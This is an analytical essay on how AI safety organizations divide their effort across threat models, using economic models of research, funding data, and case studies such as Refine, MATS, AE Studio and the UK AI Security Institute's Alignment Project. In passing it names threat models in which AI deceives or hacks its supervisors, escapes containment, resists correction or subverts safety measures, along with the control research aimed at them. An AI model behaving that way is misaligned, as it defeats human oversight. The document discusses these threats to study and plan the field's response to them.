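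His model of methods fits AI safety organizations better. A chemist who builds the right toy model has found the structure, whether or not anyone expected it. Similarly, an organization might prevent a catastrophe without convincing the rest of the field that its threat model was correct, but only if its work is useful to people who don't accept that threat model. A safety technique that developers adopt only after accepting the threat model behind it would be useless until someone settled the dispute.

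The models of Kitcher and Strevens also start with a fixed list of options. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* objects that somebody has to invent new theories, which takes people away from developing existing ones. The three founders knew about A, B and C from the start. If the correct threat model is a fourth that nobody has described, they will fail however well they divide themselves among the three. For instance, somebody had to write *Gradual Disempowerment* before anyone could found an organization to work on the threat it describes.

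### When markets bunch together

Economists have found that competition can produce too little variety. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) considers companies that can improve either a current technology or an alternative that will become useful later. By the time the alternative is profitable, another company will probably have improved on the early work, so the company that did it earns little. Companies therefore concentrate on current technologies, even though the economy would grow faster if some of them worked on the alternatives.

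Early work on an unpopular threat model may suffer in the same way. An organization might spend ten years on basic research, and newer groups might then build on it and attract most of the money once the danger becomes obvious. The early work could be very valuable to the field, but the organization has to survive long enough to do it.

Acemoglu thinks that differences among researchers are an imperfect remedy. People with unusual interests, skills or ideas may work on an alternative even when it isn't the most profitable choice. One reason the remedy is imperfect is that nothing ensures sensible proportions. In the worked example, founders who each follow their own convictions do cover B and C, but they may put too much or too little effort into either.

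A research community can also become more rewarding to join as it grows. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, compare scientific communities to computer operating systems, which become more useful as more people adopt them. A larger community offers more people to work with, and solving one of its problems earns more recognition because more people care about the answer. Kitcher held the size of the prize constant. If the prize grows quickly enough as people join, competition for credit no longer drives anyone to work elsewhere. Scientists may still compete within the community, but on problems the community has chosen.

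According to *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Brock and Durlauf showed that when scientists gain from agreeing with one another, a community can get stuck on an inferior theory. The outcome may then depend on which theory was popular first.

### How well AI safety organizations fit the models

AI safety organizations probably know more about one another than the researchers in Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation do, because there are fewer of them and groups such as MIRI and SecureBio state their concerns publicly. How many people work on each threat model is harder to learn, but in the worked example, a founder can choose correctly just by knowing that someone is working on A and no one is working on B. Broad labels could still mislead a founder, since five groups working on "misalignment" may all share one account of how it would happen.

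New organizations also tend to appear one at a time, which favors a sensible spread, but existing organizations are more likely to change direction together. If a new AI system makes one danger look urgent, every organization and donor hears about it at about the same time. Each might reasonably decide to move toward that danger, as the three founders did when they all left A.

It is less clear that founders will choose whatever helps the field most. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its leaders are free to prioritize the field's total impact. But that could mean spending a career on a threat model they consider half as likely as another, which is a lot to ask, and employees and donors would have to accept the same reasoning. The people who work on B are more likely to be those who think it is the greatest danger.

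So disagreement probably does more than altruistic planning to spread the field out. Saeri and colleagues' panel showed plenty of disagreement among experts. Krakovna's example of MIRI also fits, because MIRI came to work in a neglected area by following its own unusual assumptions. But founders who studied with the same people and depend on the same donors may disagree less than the experts on a broad panel, and finding out how much existing organizations differ requires evidence rather than models.

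Competition for credit is a poor way to spread organizations across threat models. If a catastrophe never happens, it may never be clear which threat model was correct or whose work prevented it, so there is no credit to share. Organizations get their money and reputation much earlier, from people who already have opinions about which danger matters most. If most of those people believe in one threat model, an organization that moves to another gives up support now and may never get credit to make up for it. This is closer to De Langhe and Greiff's model, in which researchers crowd together, than to Kitcher's, in which competition for credit spreads them out, although a donor can deliberately reward work on neglected threats.

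Kitcher's model of methods assumes that at most one method will work. Several AI threats may be real at once, but allowing for this doesn't change the result of the worked example. Suppose threats A and B can both be real, with independent probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. Founders who choose in turn to maximize humanity's chance of survival still pick A, then B, then A. That chance is 0.760, as before, compared with 0.662 if all three work on A.

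The field differs most from Zollman's model in the evidence it gets, since the doctors in the model get a clear result from every patient. Some organizations do get regular evidence. SecureBio's AI group can test each new AI model on laboratory tasks to see whether the danger it studies is growing. A group that worries about systems far more capable than today's has no comparable test, and it could work for many years without a result that would change a skeptic's mind or its own. Its stubbornness would preserve a rival view, as in the model, but nothing would end the disagreement.

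## How much the existing organizations' bets differ

AI safety organizations use many different methods, but most of those that do technical research work on versions of one danger, an AI that doesn't do what its makers want. A more exact comparison is hard because nobody seems to have published a map of organizations by threat model, although people in the field have asked for one. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* charts tasks, and its author expects it to be incomplete. The available counts sort organizations by method or research agenda.

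### What the counts cover

In September 2025, about 70 organizations, with the equivalent of 645 full-time staff, did technical AI safety work. Another 45, with 489 staff, did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The list behind these totals sorts the technical groups mostly by method, such as interpretability or evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do). It puts all of Anthropic's technical safety staff under interpretability, even though the company works on several kinds of danger. An evaluations group might test whether a model helps with bioweapons, whether it deceives people, or both.

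The totals are also rough, with errors in both directions. The list includes a few groups that had already closed and counts one group twice. It leaves out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without calling it that. It lists 10 staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, while someone who works there counted about 18. It lists 25 at a Cambridge center with a broad program in AI ethics, but perhaps a quarter of them work on the risks of advanced AI.

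Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is more useful here because it sorts research by agenda and links many agendas to the problems they might help solve. The problems come from a list published in 2023 by the researcher known as davidad. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the project's website, gives the number of agendas linked to each problem, though one agenda can count toward several problems.

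| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| AIs with very different goals will all seek power and self-preservation | 8 |
| An AI in a sealed environment might escape | 8 |
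| An AI has reasons to resist correction | 6 |
| Whatever prevents a catastrophe should be fair and not concentrate power | 4 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| AIs with humanlike minds may still be unsafe | 3 |
| People can't bargain with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may itself require dangerous AI | 1 |
| The plans for preventing one may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

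The top three problems have 79 of the 128 links, or 62 percent, while the bottom six have 14. These links are only Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's best guess about what each agenda would affect if it succeeded. A problem with few links also isn't always neglected, because work on another problem may help with it. For example, no agenda is linked to plans that are too complex to check, but 26 are linked to a superintelligence that fools its supervisors, and a good way to catch deception would probably help people check complicated plans too.

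Nearly all thirteen problems concern a superintelligence that people can't control. If researchers covered all thirteen equally, they would still be working on much the same threat model. Arb deliberately left out misuse and policy, so its review can't show whether the whole field neglects them. Arb also admits that the review mostly captures work on problems that are already clear enough to write a paper about.

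Headcounts are even more lopsided. Arb estimates that more than 500 people, "in some sense", work on iterative alignment, adjusting a language model's outputs through training until it behaves well. It puts AI control at 5 to 50 people and chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, at 10 to 100. It estimates that 1 to 10 people study how stories about AI influence the models trained on them.

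Iterative alignment depends on many assumptions. Supporters of iterative alignment, according to Arb, assume that progress will be smooth, that language models will scale up to AGI, that training won't produce a model that pursues hidden goals of its own, and that it would be hard for a model to deceive people on its first attempt. If one of these assumptions is wrong, much of the work of those 500 people could fail at the same time.

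Control researchers start from nearly the opposite assumption, that the first transformative AIs are misaligned and actively trying to get around safety measures, and they look for ways to get useful work out of them anyway. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have people working on both control and iterative alignment, so each is hedging within a single threat model.

### The field in 2022

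Organizations were already concentrated on misalignment in 2022. That year, Thomas and Eli listed 24 groups and research efforts, and the problem each one addressed, in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. Only two clearly worked on something other than AI that fails to do what its makers want. The Center on Long-Term Risk wanted to prevent futures with enormous suffering, and Encultured worried about coordination failures among many powerful actors. Thomas and Eli set out to cover alignment, which would explain why they listed no group devoted to misuse. They spent about 75 hours on the document and warned that the people they described hadn't endorsed it.

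The groups they listed made different assumptions about how people would build AGI. CHAI's best-known proposal was to make an AI uncertain about what people want, so that it would defer to them. As Eli understood it, CHAI's own researchers expected this to help mainly if deep learning, the method behind today's language models, did not lead to AGI. Thomas was about 95 percent confident that deep learning would. He put the chance that AGI would work like a human brain at only about 30 percent, but thought it was very good that a few people were preparing for that case. Krakovna had made the same argument for MIRI's research.

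### Nine organizations

The table shows some of the range of threat models in the field. The entries for Redwood Research, Truthful AI and xAI come from Arb, and the one for the Center on Long-Term Risk comes from Thomas and Eli and may be out of date. The others are based mainly on what the organizations or their staff have published.

| Organization | Threat model | Main work | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
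| MIRI | Smarter-than-human AI that nobody has managed to align | Public communication and AI governance | Specialist |
| Redwood Research | Early powerful AIs that try to subvert safety measures | Control | Specialist |
| Truthful AI | Language models that become broadly misaligned after narrow training | Experiments on language models | Specialist |
| SecureBio's AI group | People who use AI to cause a biological catastrophe | Tests of AI on laboratory tasks | Specialist |
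| Center on Long-Term Risk (2022) | Futures with enormous suffering | Game theory and research on cooperation | Mostly specialist |
| Jan Kulveit's group in Prague | Gradual disempowerment, among others | Research on how AI systems and people interact | Between the two |
| xAI's safety teams | Misuse, at least nominally | Model evaluation and safeguards | Specialist in name |
| Google DeepMind's safety teams | Misuse and misalignment | Technical research and risk assessment | Generalist |
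| Anthropic | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research | Safety research, safeguards and policy proposals | Generalist |

Each of the main dangers has at least one of these nine organizations working on it, so the specialists have not all chosen the same threat model. But the nine are not a representative sample, since a random selection of technical groups would contain many more that work on misalignment.

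MIRI, Redwood and Truthful AI all work on misalignment, but they wouldn't necessarily fail together. Redwood's work is useful only if the first dangerous AIs are weak enough for people to contain. MIRI is preparing for an AI that nobody could contain, and its plan depends on governments agreeing to stop AI development. Redwood's approach would look wise and MIRI's unnecessary if an AI were easy to contain, and the reverse if it escaped at once.

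### What a shared flaw costs

If five organizations each have a 20 percent chance of success and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.672. Now suppose that all five rely on an assumption that has a 50 percent chance of being false. If it is false, they all fail. If it is true, each has a 40 percent chance. Each organization still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now

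0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) = 0.461.

Adding more organizations that all depend on the doubtful assumption can never raise the chance of at least one success above 0.5. With twenty independent organizations, that chance would be 0.988.

A sixth organization that shared the assumption would raise the total from 0.461 to only 0.477. One with the same 20 percent chance of success that didn't need the assumption would raise it to 0.569. Even with a 3 percent chance, an organization that didn't need the assumption would add slightly more than the one that shared it. A funder who looked only at each organization's own chance of success would choose the one with the 20 percent chance, which would usually be a mistake.

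This calculation applies when one success is enough. With joint threats, correlation has the opposite effect. Suppose there are five dangers, and the organization working on each has an 80 percent chance of averting it. If the outcomes are independent, humanity avoids all five with probability 0.8⁵, or 32.8 percent. If a shared flaw makes all the organizations fail one time in ten, but each still has an 80 percent chance overall, the probability rises to 49.9 percent. This is because more of the failures happen together, leaving more cases in which nothing goes wrong.

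A shared flaw does the most damage when organizations are trying different solutions to the same danger, as they are in much of technical AI safety research.

### Soares's hard problem

In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* that most of the field did share a flaw. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly extend far beyond anything its training covered, while its alignment will not. He calls this the sharp left turn. He compares it to human evolution, which shaped people to have children but didn't stop them from inventing birth control once they were clever enough. Soares asked whether each of the main alignment proposals would still work after such a change.

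One proposal was to train a second AI system to report what the first one believes, so that people could catch the first as soon as it considered deceiving them. Soares objected that the first system might start to think in concepts that the second couldn't interpret. If the second became capable enough to keep up, people would have to make sure it stayed honest too, which is the original problem. Another proposal was to divide the work among many narrow AI services, none of which would be a dangerous agent. Soares thought the services would either be too weak to matter or include a dangerous one.

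These research agendas have little in common, but he thinks both fail for the same reason. He counted at least nine approaches that assumed the hard problem away or hoped to avoid it. About three approaches that MIRI supported were attacking part of it, and one or two others might help if they succeeded beyond his expectations. Two more could make AI slightly safer if someone else solved the main problem.

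Soares didn't expect any particular approach to succeed. He asked for more independent attempts, and wrote that with "a hundred pretty-uncorrelated agendas" he would start to think the odds might be favorable. If one success were enough and the agendas were fully independent, each would need only about a 0.7 percent chance of success to give a 50 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

One of the people who proposed building truthful AI replied that the project was never meant to solve the hard part of alignment, but that it might help society deal with later problems and attract talented people who would otherwise work on something else. He or she could not yet see the hard part clearly, and worried that research aimed directly at it too early would miss the point. Another reply came from someone who had designed an agent that provably wouldn't try to kill everyone if one setting was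 high enough, and who complained that hardly anyone discussed it. The design would need an impractical amount of computing, but its absence from Soares's tally suggests that the tally was incomplete.

There are other reasons for caution. Soares wrote most of the other researchers' parts in his dialogues himself and said he had probably misunderstood some of them. He also acknowledged that MIRI had funded, or offered to fund, nearly everyone whose work he thought addressed the hard problem.

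The shared assumption is a flaw only if Soares is right about the sharp left turn. DeepMind's researchers assume there will be no such sudden jump. If they are right, most of the approaches he criticized could still work, and some of those he praised would be unnecessary. The field therefore has bets on both sides, but by Soares's account far more people are betting against a sharp left turn. That would be reasonable if one were very unlikely, but harder to defend if it were about as likely as not.

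### Shared money, training and models

Organizations can also fail together because they depend on the same people. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht traces the similarity of AI safety policy groups to the field's early years. A few funders, above all Open Philanthropy, decided which organizations to start, and they had similar ideas about what made an organization good. New groups copied the successful ones, and many of their staff came through the same universities and career programs.

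Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still appears often in Arb's review, which it also funded. For agendas that study or adjust the behavior of today's language models, Arb nearly always lists Coefficient Giving or an AI company among the funders. Other donors are growing, but this adds variety only if they choose differently. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, and that Macroscopic Ventures planned to donate $100 million in 2026, though perhaps not all of it to AI safety.

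Even donors with different opinions might all reject the same kind of project. A funder who has to justify each grant in advance will prefer work with clear goals and measurable results. A public consultation on how AI should behave, for instance, is harder to justify because its value depends on what the participants come up with. Each refusal may be sensible, but if every funder applies the same test, nobody funds the projects that fail it. Nobody knows how much good work the field loses this way, since projects that never start produce no results.

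Training can also make opinions converge. Thomas wrote most of the 2022 list of alignment groups during a training program in which John Wentworth, an independent researcher, mentored him. Earlier that year, Wentworth had said on the AXRP podcast, in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), that Anthropic was not even trying to address the core problems. Thomas made nearly the same criticism of Anthropic's work on language models. He may have reached it independently, or chosen Wentworth as a mentor because they already agreed, but counting the two criticisms as separate judgments would probably overstate the evidence.

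The organizations' most common dependence may be on AI companies' models. Researchers who study deception, monitoring or emergent misalignment (in which training on one narrow bad task makes a model misbehave generally) run most of their experiments on language models, many of which come from a few companies. If the first dangerous AI works very differently from these models, results from several agendas could become obsolete at once. CHAI's proposal and the research on brainlike AGI hedge against this, but very few people work on them.

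The shared dependence also has advantages. When many groups study the same models, they can check one another's results, and their findings apply to systems that people use. Studying an unlikely kind of AI just to be different would make little sense. The calculation with six organizations supports adding a few groups that study other kinds of AI, but it doesn't support moving most researchers away from language models.

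### When agreement is a good sign

Wentworth considers some convergence encouraging. In the interview, he said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had "all come from extremely different directions" but were working on basically the same problem, which was what abstraction is and where people get the concepts they use to understand the world. Wentworth had started with problems in biology and economics and kept running into the same obstacles. He thought people tend toward similar views the longer they work on alignment, because finding the real difficulties takes time.

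If this is right, sending one of the three to work on something else for the sake of variety would be wasteful. Agreement among people who reason independently is evidence that they have found something important. Suppose a problem has a 1 percent chance of being the central one in its field. Each researcher has a 50 percent chance of ending up working on it if it is central, and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. When three researchers independently end up working on it, the probability that it is central rises to 56 percent. If two of them got the idea from the third, it rises to only 5 percent.

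The three researchers' independence is therefore crucial, but they were only partly independent. Wentworth had read MIRI's work for years and attended its summer program in 2019, and Garrabrant worked with MIRI's support. Wentworth replied that many other people, including many of MIRI's own employees, had followed its work just as closely without adopting its views. That is a fair point, but it also means that the long process he describes doesn't bring everyone to the same conclusions.

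It is also easy to find three people who agree in a field of several hundred. A better test would be to choose researchers before knowing their conclusions, follow them for several years and count how many end up working on the same problem. The study would have to include those who left the field, because a field can appear to converge when the people who disagree leave.

Variety is still valuable when convergence is real. In the example with thirty people, a probability of 0.9 for one threat model didn't justify putting everyone on it. The three researchers had also converged on a question without agreeing on its answer. Soares thought Wentworth's approach addressed the real problem, but he doubted the main hypothesis behind it.

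### Advocates who share a reputation

One organization's failure in research usually does little harm to the others, but Leicht argues that a group's mistakes in public advocacy damage all AI safety groups because politicians see them as a single movement. Suppose five groups each run a campaign with an independent 10 percent chance of causing a scandal. Each group then has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of suffering from a scandal if politicians can't tell the groups apart, compared with 10 percent if they can.

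Leicht gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. Some organizations campaigned hard for it, and in his view, most safety groups suffered when the effort backfired. He compares this with the climate movement. When Extinction Rebellion stages extreme protests, some other climate groups face a backlash, but groups known for a specific and different subject mostly escape it.

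Groups can interfere with each other without disagreeing about policy. One group might ally with workers who fear losing their jobs to AI, while another advises national security officials on how to prevent an attack. Both could be right, but if the officials come to see AI safety as a left-wing cause, the second group may lose access to them. Similarly, an official who associates SecureBio's biological tests with MIRI's call to halt AI development could give the tests less weight, though the two organizations work on different dangers.

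Leicht's *The Flood* (2026) describes a sharper conflict. Two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, published a draft bill that would turn the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into a federal law and, in exchange, override many other state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that left out the bill's safety provisions and linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings.

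Those groups were betting that a better deal would come later and that they needed allies such as labor unions and child safety campaigners until then. Leicht calls this a reasonable bet for any one organization. But a politician who wanted to trade state laws for federal safety rules might now expect the whole safety movement to attack, even if some organizations would welcome the trade. One group's bet can therefore prevent another from making a different one. Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it probably wouldn't have passed anyway, and he can't say how many politicians the campaign deterred.

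A movement with only a few political organizations is also easier to oppose. In a Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress, supporters of AI safety spent heavily to elect Alex Bores, and an opposing group, Leading the Future, spent heavily to defeat him. Leicht puts the spending in Bores's favor at $19 million. The early favorite, Micah Lasher, won anyway. Leicht thinks that politicians are learning from such contests to avoid the subject of AI, and that safety donors would meet less resistance if they supported groups with different political allies.

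Political operatives might answer that the movement should concentrate its money on one strategy. On this view, Democrats are the party most likely to regulate technology, and they can't win without labor and child safety groups, so a safety movement that offends those groups will achieve nothing. Leicht takes the argument seriously but thinks it overestimates what additional money can do. A group needs enough money to develop a message that politicians are willing to adopt. After that, more spending mostly goes into elections that are very hard to influence, and the same money could help another group win over politicians who would never listen to the first.

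## What coordination adds and how attempts at it have gone

Most technical AI safety groups work on some version of misalignment, though nobody planned this. Some people have tried to make the field more varied by training researchers with unusual ideas or funding neglected work. Coordination can mean anything from publishing a list of organizations to telling each one what to work on, and the portfolio argument doesn't depend on every form of it.

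| Form of coordination | What it supplies | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing who works on what | Founders can see which threat models nobody covers | They may not want to cover them |
| Sharing results, including failures | Organizations stop repeating one another's mistakes | One unlucky result can discourage everybody |
| A funder who fills gaps | Unpopular work gets money | Somebody still has to want to do the work |
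| A planner who assigns topics | Coverage matches the planner's credences | The planner's credences may be wrong |

### What each form is worth

In the example with three founders, the field's chance of success rises from 0.546 to 0.644 if the founders enter one at a time, know what the others work on and want to help the field. A planner with the same credences could do no better with three specialists, so founders like these need only a list of who works on what.

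Even with a list, all three organizations might leave A for B at once if they react to the same news. They can avoid this by telling one another their plans before acting on them, which requires regular contact but no central planner.

Sharing failures saves effort within a threat model. Suppose three organizations are looking for the one technique out of ten that works, and each has time to test two. If they take turns and publish every failure, they test six different techniques and find the right one with probability 0.6. If they keep their failures secret, they sometimes repeat one another's tests, and the probability falls to 0.488. The drawback, as in Zollman's model, is that a misleading result that reaches everyone can end work on the better option.

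When founders also want credit, all three may stay on A, so a funder who fills gaps becomes important. In the example, the funder would need to make B only about 10 percent more rewarding to persuade one of them to move. In practice, the increase would probably have to be larger, because a founder who moves may also lose colleagues and existing donors. A subsidy also cannot help an organization that nobody is willing to start.

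### When planning makes a field narrower

Suppose one person in three has credences of 0.8 in A, 0.15 in B and 0.05 in C. That person would put all three organizations on A. The others hold the original credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and would put two organizations on A and one on B.

If one of these people plans the whole field, there is a one in three chance that nobody works on B. If three of them found organizations in turn, nobody works on B only if the second and third founders are both unusually confident about A, and the chance of that is one in nine. By the original credences, the planned field succeeds with probability 0.611 on average, and the unplanned one with 0.633. The unplanned field's advantage is small, and it depends on the founders forming their credences independently. If they all got their credences from the same teacher, they would do no better than a single planner.

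A planner can try to avoid this by averaging the opinions of many experts or by supporting several options. The leaders of the Manhattan Project supported several options, but they also needed the Navy's work on thermal diffusion, which was never part of their plan.

Planners also can't assign anyone to a threat model that nobody has described yet, and the people they assign may do poor work on a danger they don't believe in.

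### Why joint threats need more coordination

Suppose five organizations each choose one of five threat models at random, and one organization is enough to deal with any of them. If only one threat model is correct and all five are equally likely, the chance that somebody is working on it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.672. If all five threats are real and neglecting any of them is fatal, the organizations must choose five different ones, and the chance of that is 5!/5⁵, or 0.038.

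Coordination that spread the organizations perfectly would guarantee success in both cases, so it would add 0.328 to the chance of success with rival threat models and 0.962 with joint threats.

Coordination adds less when neglect isn't always fatal. If each neglected threat has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, humanity survives with probability 0.844 even without coordination, so perfect coordination adds only 0.156. In this example, joint threats need more coordination than rivals only if each neglected threat has more than about a 22 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

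Joint threats, such as a misaligned AI recruiting a criminal, can also end up being nobody's responsibility. For serious joint threats, it is worth having somebody who looks for gaps and can fund work to fill them, though that person still doesn't need the power to assign topics.

### Refine

In 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture tried to create variety directly. Adam Shimi, who worked there, thought none of the existing approaches to alignment looked like a full solution. He started Refine, an incubator for people who would invent radically different research agendas. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, paid for it.

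Refine lasted three months. Participants spent the first two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and the basic difficulties of studying alignment, and the next ten proposing ideas, getting feedback and writing. Shimi, a generalist, mentored them himself because established researchers tend to steer newcomers toward their own approaches. Of the five participants, two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment mostly on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia.

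In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi gave the program 0 out of 5 on its original target. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established ones. Of the others, one was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment.

Shimi first blamed the applicant pool. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for rationalists and effective altruists, two communities that already supply many AI safety researchers, so there was no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who could generate their own ideas, learn from mistakes and work independently. He wished he had started by teaching the participants more about existing research and having them look for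 holes in accounts of the alignment problem.

More teaching might have made the participants better researchers without making them more original. All five finished with what Shimi considered a deep understanding of the alignment problem, but none had a radically new agenda. People who learn the same account of a problem may well look for similar solutions.

Five participants are too few to show that this kind of program can't work. They published about 25 posts during it, and all of them said they would highly recommend it. But Shimi had an incentive to present his own program as a success, so his harsh verdict is believable. Even if all five participants had succeeded, the field would have gained five new agendas for misalignment rather than five new threat models.

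Shimi also came to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it left the hardest question, what would actually solve alignment, to the next generation. He thought this could make sense if there were plenty of time, or if he had no plan of his own. But he did have one, so he returned to his own research, and Conjecture planned no further rounds. Specialists generally have little reason to spend years creating alternatives to an approach they believe in.

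### How many approaches are enough

MATS, a program that trains newcomers under established researchers, has a less ambitious aim. It describes its mentors' agendas as a diverse portfolio that might be useful in different scenarios. In 2023, these agendas included tests for dangerous capabilities, interpretability, the sharp left turn that Soares fears, and ways to prevent conflict between AI systems.

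That year, a critic argued in an open letter that MATS should train more people to find flaws in research and fewer to produce it. AI companies were planning to have language models do alignment research, and the critic expected the models to overtake much of the work that MATS supported, though people would still have to judge what the models produced. The critic also thought some other work was worth keeping in case AI didn't speed up science as expected.

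The critic also thought that the field needed only about five to seven theoretical approaches to alignment, or even fewer, because time and resources were short. Developers could use several together, each covering part of what people value. Three or four sound approaches would cover nearly all of it, and it wouldn't matter much which ones they were. The critic therefore preferred improving the existing approaches to looking for new ones.

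MATS agreed that its agendas were a hedge but said they also supported one another. Interpretability, for example, could help people check AI systems that do research. The program's director thought there was some chance that alignment would need a radically new method. Still, MATS tried to combine broad knowledge with technical depth and careful reasoning rather than maximize originality.

The main question is whether the existing approaches could all fail together. The critic is right that more variety adds little if three or four of them would work in combination, but if they share a flaw like the one Soares described, improving every one of them wouldn't be enough.

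MATS has some of a planner's power because it chooses which mentors get trainees. But the mentors choose their own topics, and trainees mostly learn existing agendas. The program can therefore sustain a small agenda more easily than create a new one.

### AE Studio's neglected approaches

AE Studio, a technology company with an alignment research team, chooses approaches partly because others neglect them. It compares this to taking many shots on goal: each approach may have only a small chance of being the one that matters, but together they make success much more likely. Fifty independent approaches with a 2 percent chance each would have a 64 percent chance of at least one success. The company provides engineers and computing power to find out quickly which ideas work.

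AE Studio does what the second founder does in the worked example, and nobody had to assign it a topic. But its approaches all aim to align AI, so it specializes in misalignment and pursues varied agendas within it.

AE Studio also surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. According to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, they generally thought that current research wasn't on track to solve alignment before AGI and that existing agendas didn't cover large parts of the space of plausible approaches. In written comments, respondents complained about poor coordination and described the community as insular and too influenced by a few leading thinkers.

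Yet they predicted accurately which research directions their colleagues would find promising, so ignorance of one another's opinions probably isn't keeping them from spreading out across more directions. They were most excited about evaluations and interpretability and much less about theory. Like Kitcher's chemists, each person may prefer the most promising method even though everyone can see the group is leaving gaps.

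AE Studio took the results as support for pursuing neglected approaches, which is its own line of work. It acknowledged this interest and said its approaches would probably count as unpopular theory. But researchers may neglect an approach because it is unpromising, and more than 60 percent of respondents supported a different response, pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically.

The sample also has weaknesses. AE Studio recruited almost everyone through posts on two online forums, and only about 40 percent of the alignment researchers had been in the field for two years or more. The survey also predates Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving, and some opinions have changed since. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes a researcher who quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a program director at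 a British research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. AE Studio still states on its website that under 10 percent of alignment researchers expect current methods to succeed before AGI arrives, but that may no longer be true.

### A government fund for alignment

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has far more money to fund varied research. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that new contributions in February 2026 raised the total to more than £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI.

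AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how it chose the recipients from more than 800 applications across 42 countries. AISI assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability and whether people could act on the results. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals, and AISI funded 60 with grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

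AISI wanted many disciplines to contribute, and it reached people whom Refine's advertisements could not. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep advanced AI under control. Two researchers at Stanford are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system with as little ability as possible to pursue its own goals.

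However, the economists and the Stanford researchers are working on the same danger, AI that doesn't do what people intend. The fund was never meant to cover misuse or gradual disempowerment, so it adds variety only within one threat model. Even within that threat model, the published criteria apply to each proposal separately. In the calculation with six organizations, a proposal's value depended heavily on whether it shared an assumption with the others, which a funder can miss by scoring proposals one at a time. The moderation board may have considered this, but AISI doesn't list it as a criterion.

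An organization would also be unwise to build its whole plan around the fund. AISI first said the next round would open in summer 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar program was unlikely that year, though other academic grants would follow.

Organizations don't seem to need a funder like this to tell them what to specialize in. AISI chose among proposals that applicants had designed themselves, and MIRI arrived at its unusual research by following its own assumptions. But organizations may need such a funder to keep going, particularly if their work is unpopular with other donors.

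### Funding by lottery

A funder who looks for gaps must still decide which ones are worth filling, and may repeat a planner's mistakes. Choosing among acceptable proposals by lottery reduces the influence of the funder's opinions. Avin used computer simulations in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* to study whether such lotteries would help science.

His model is a version of Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape, where each point is a possible project and its height is the project's significance:

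1. Each scientist has a grant for one project, which lasts two to seven years.
2. When the grant ends, the project's significance counts toward the community's total. Repeating the project is then worth nothing.
3. The scientist proposes the best neighboring project and competes for money with newcomers, who start at random points.
4. The funder chooses among the proposals, and the process continues for fifty simulated years.

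Avin compared several ways of choosing which proposals to fund. In his version of peer review, the funder picks the best proposals but can judge only those close to past work. A lottery ignores quality. Under what he calls triage, half the money goes to the best proposals the funder can judge, and a lottery distributes the other half among proposals it can't judge. As a benchmark, he used an imaginary funder who knows the true value of every project.

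On large landscapes, the lottery did much better than peer review. Avin also ran a version in which major discoveries make similar projects less valuable and open new areas elsewhere. In that version, the lottery and triage did about as well as the funder who knew everything. Peer review kept funding projects near past successes, while the lottery let newcomers explore other areas.

The result depends on how poorly reviewers judge unfamiliar work. The lottery beat peer review when reviewers could see two or three steps beyond existing projects, and triage still did slightly better than peer review when they could see four or five. Avin considers such limited vision realistic because a study of real grant reviews found that scores dropped steeply when more than 70 percent of a proposal's key terms were new to the literature.

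In an earlier version of the paper, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, choosing by past success was slightly better than a lottery on small landscapes. There may be thousands of possible research projects on alignment but only a handful of broad threat models, so the simulations support lotteries more for choosing among research agendas than among threat models.

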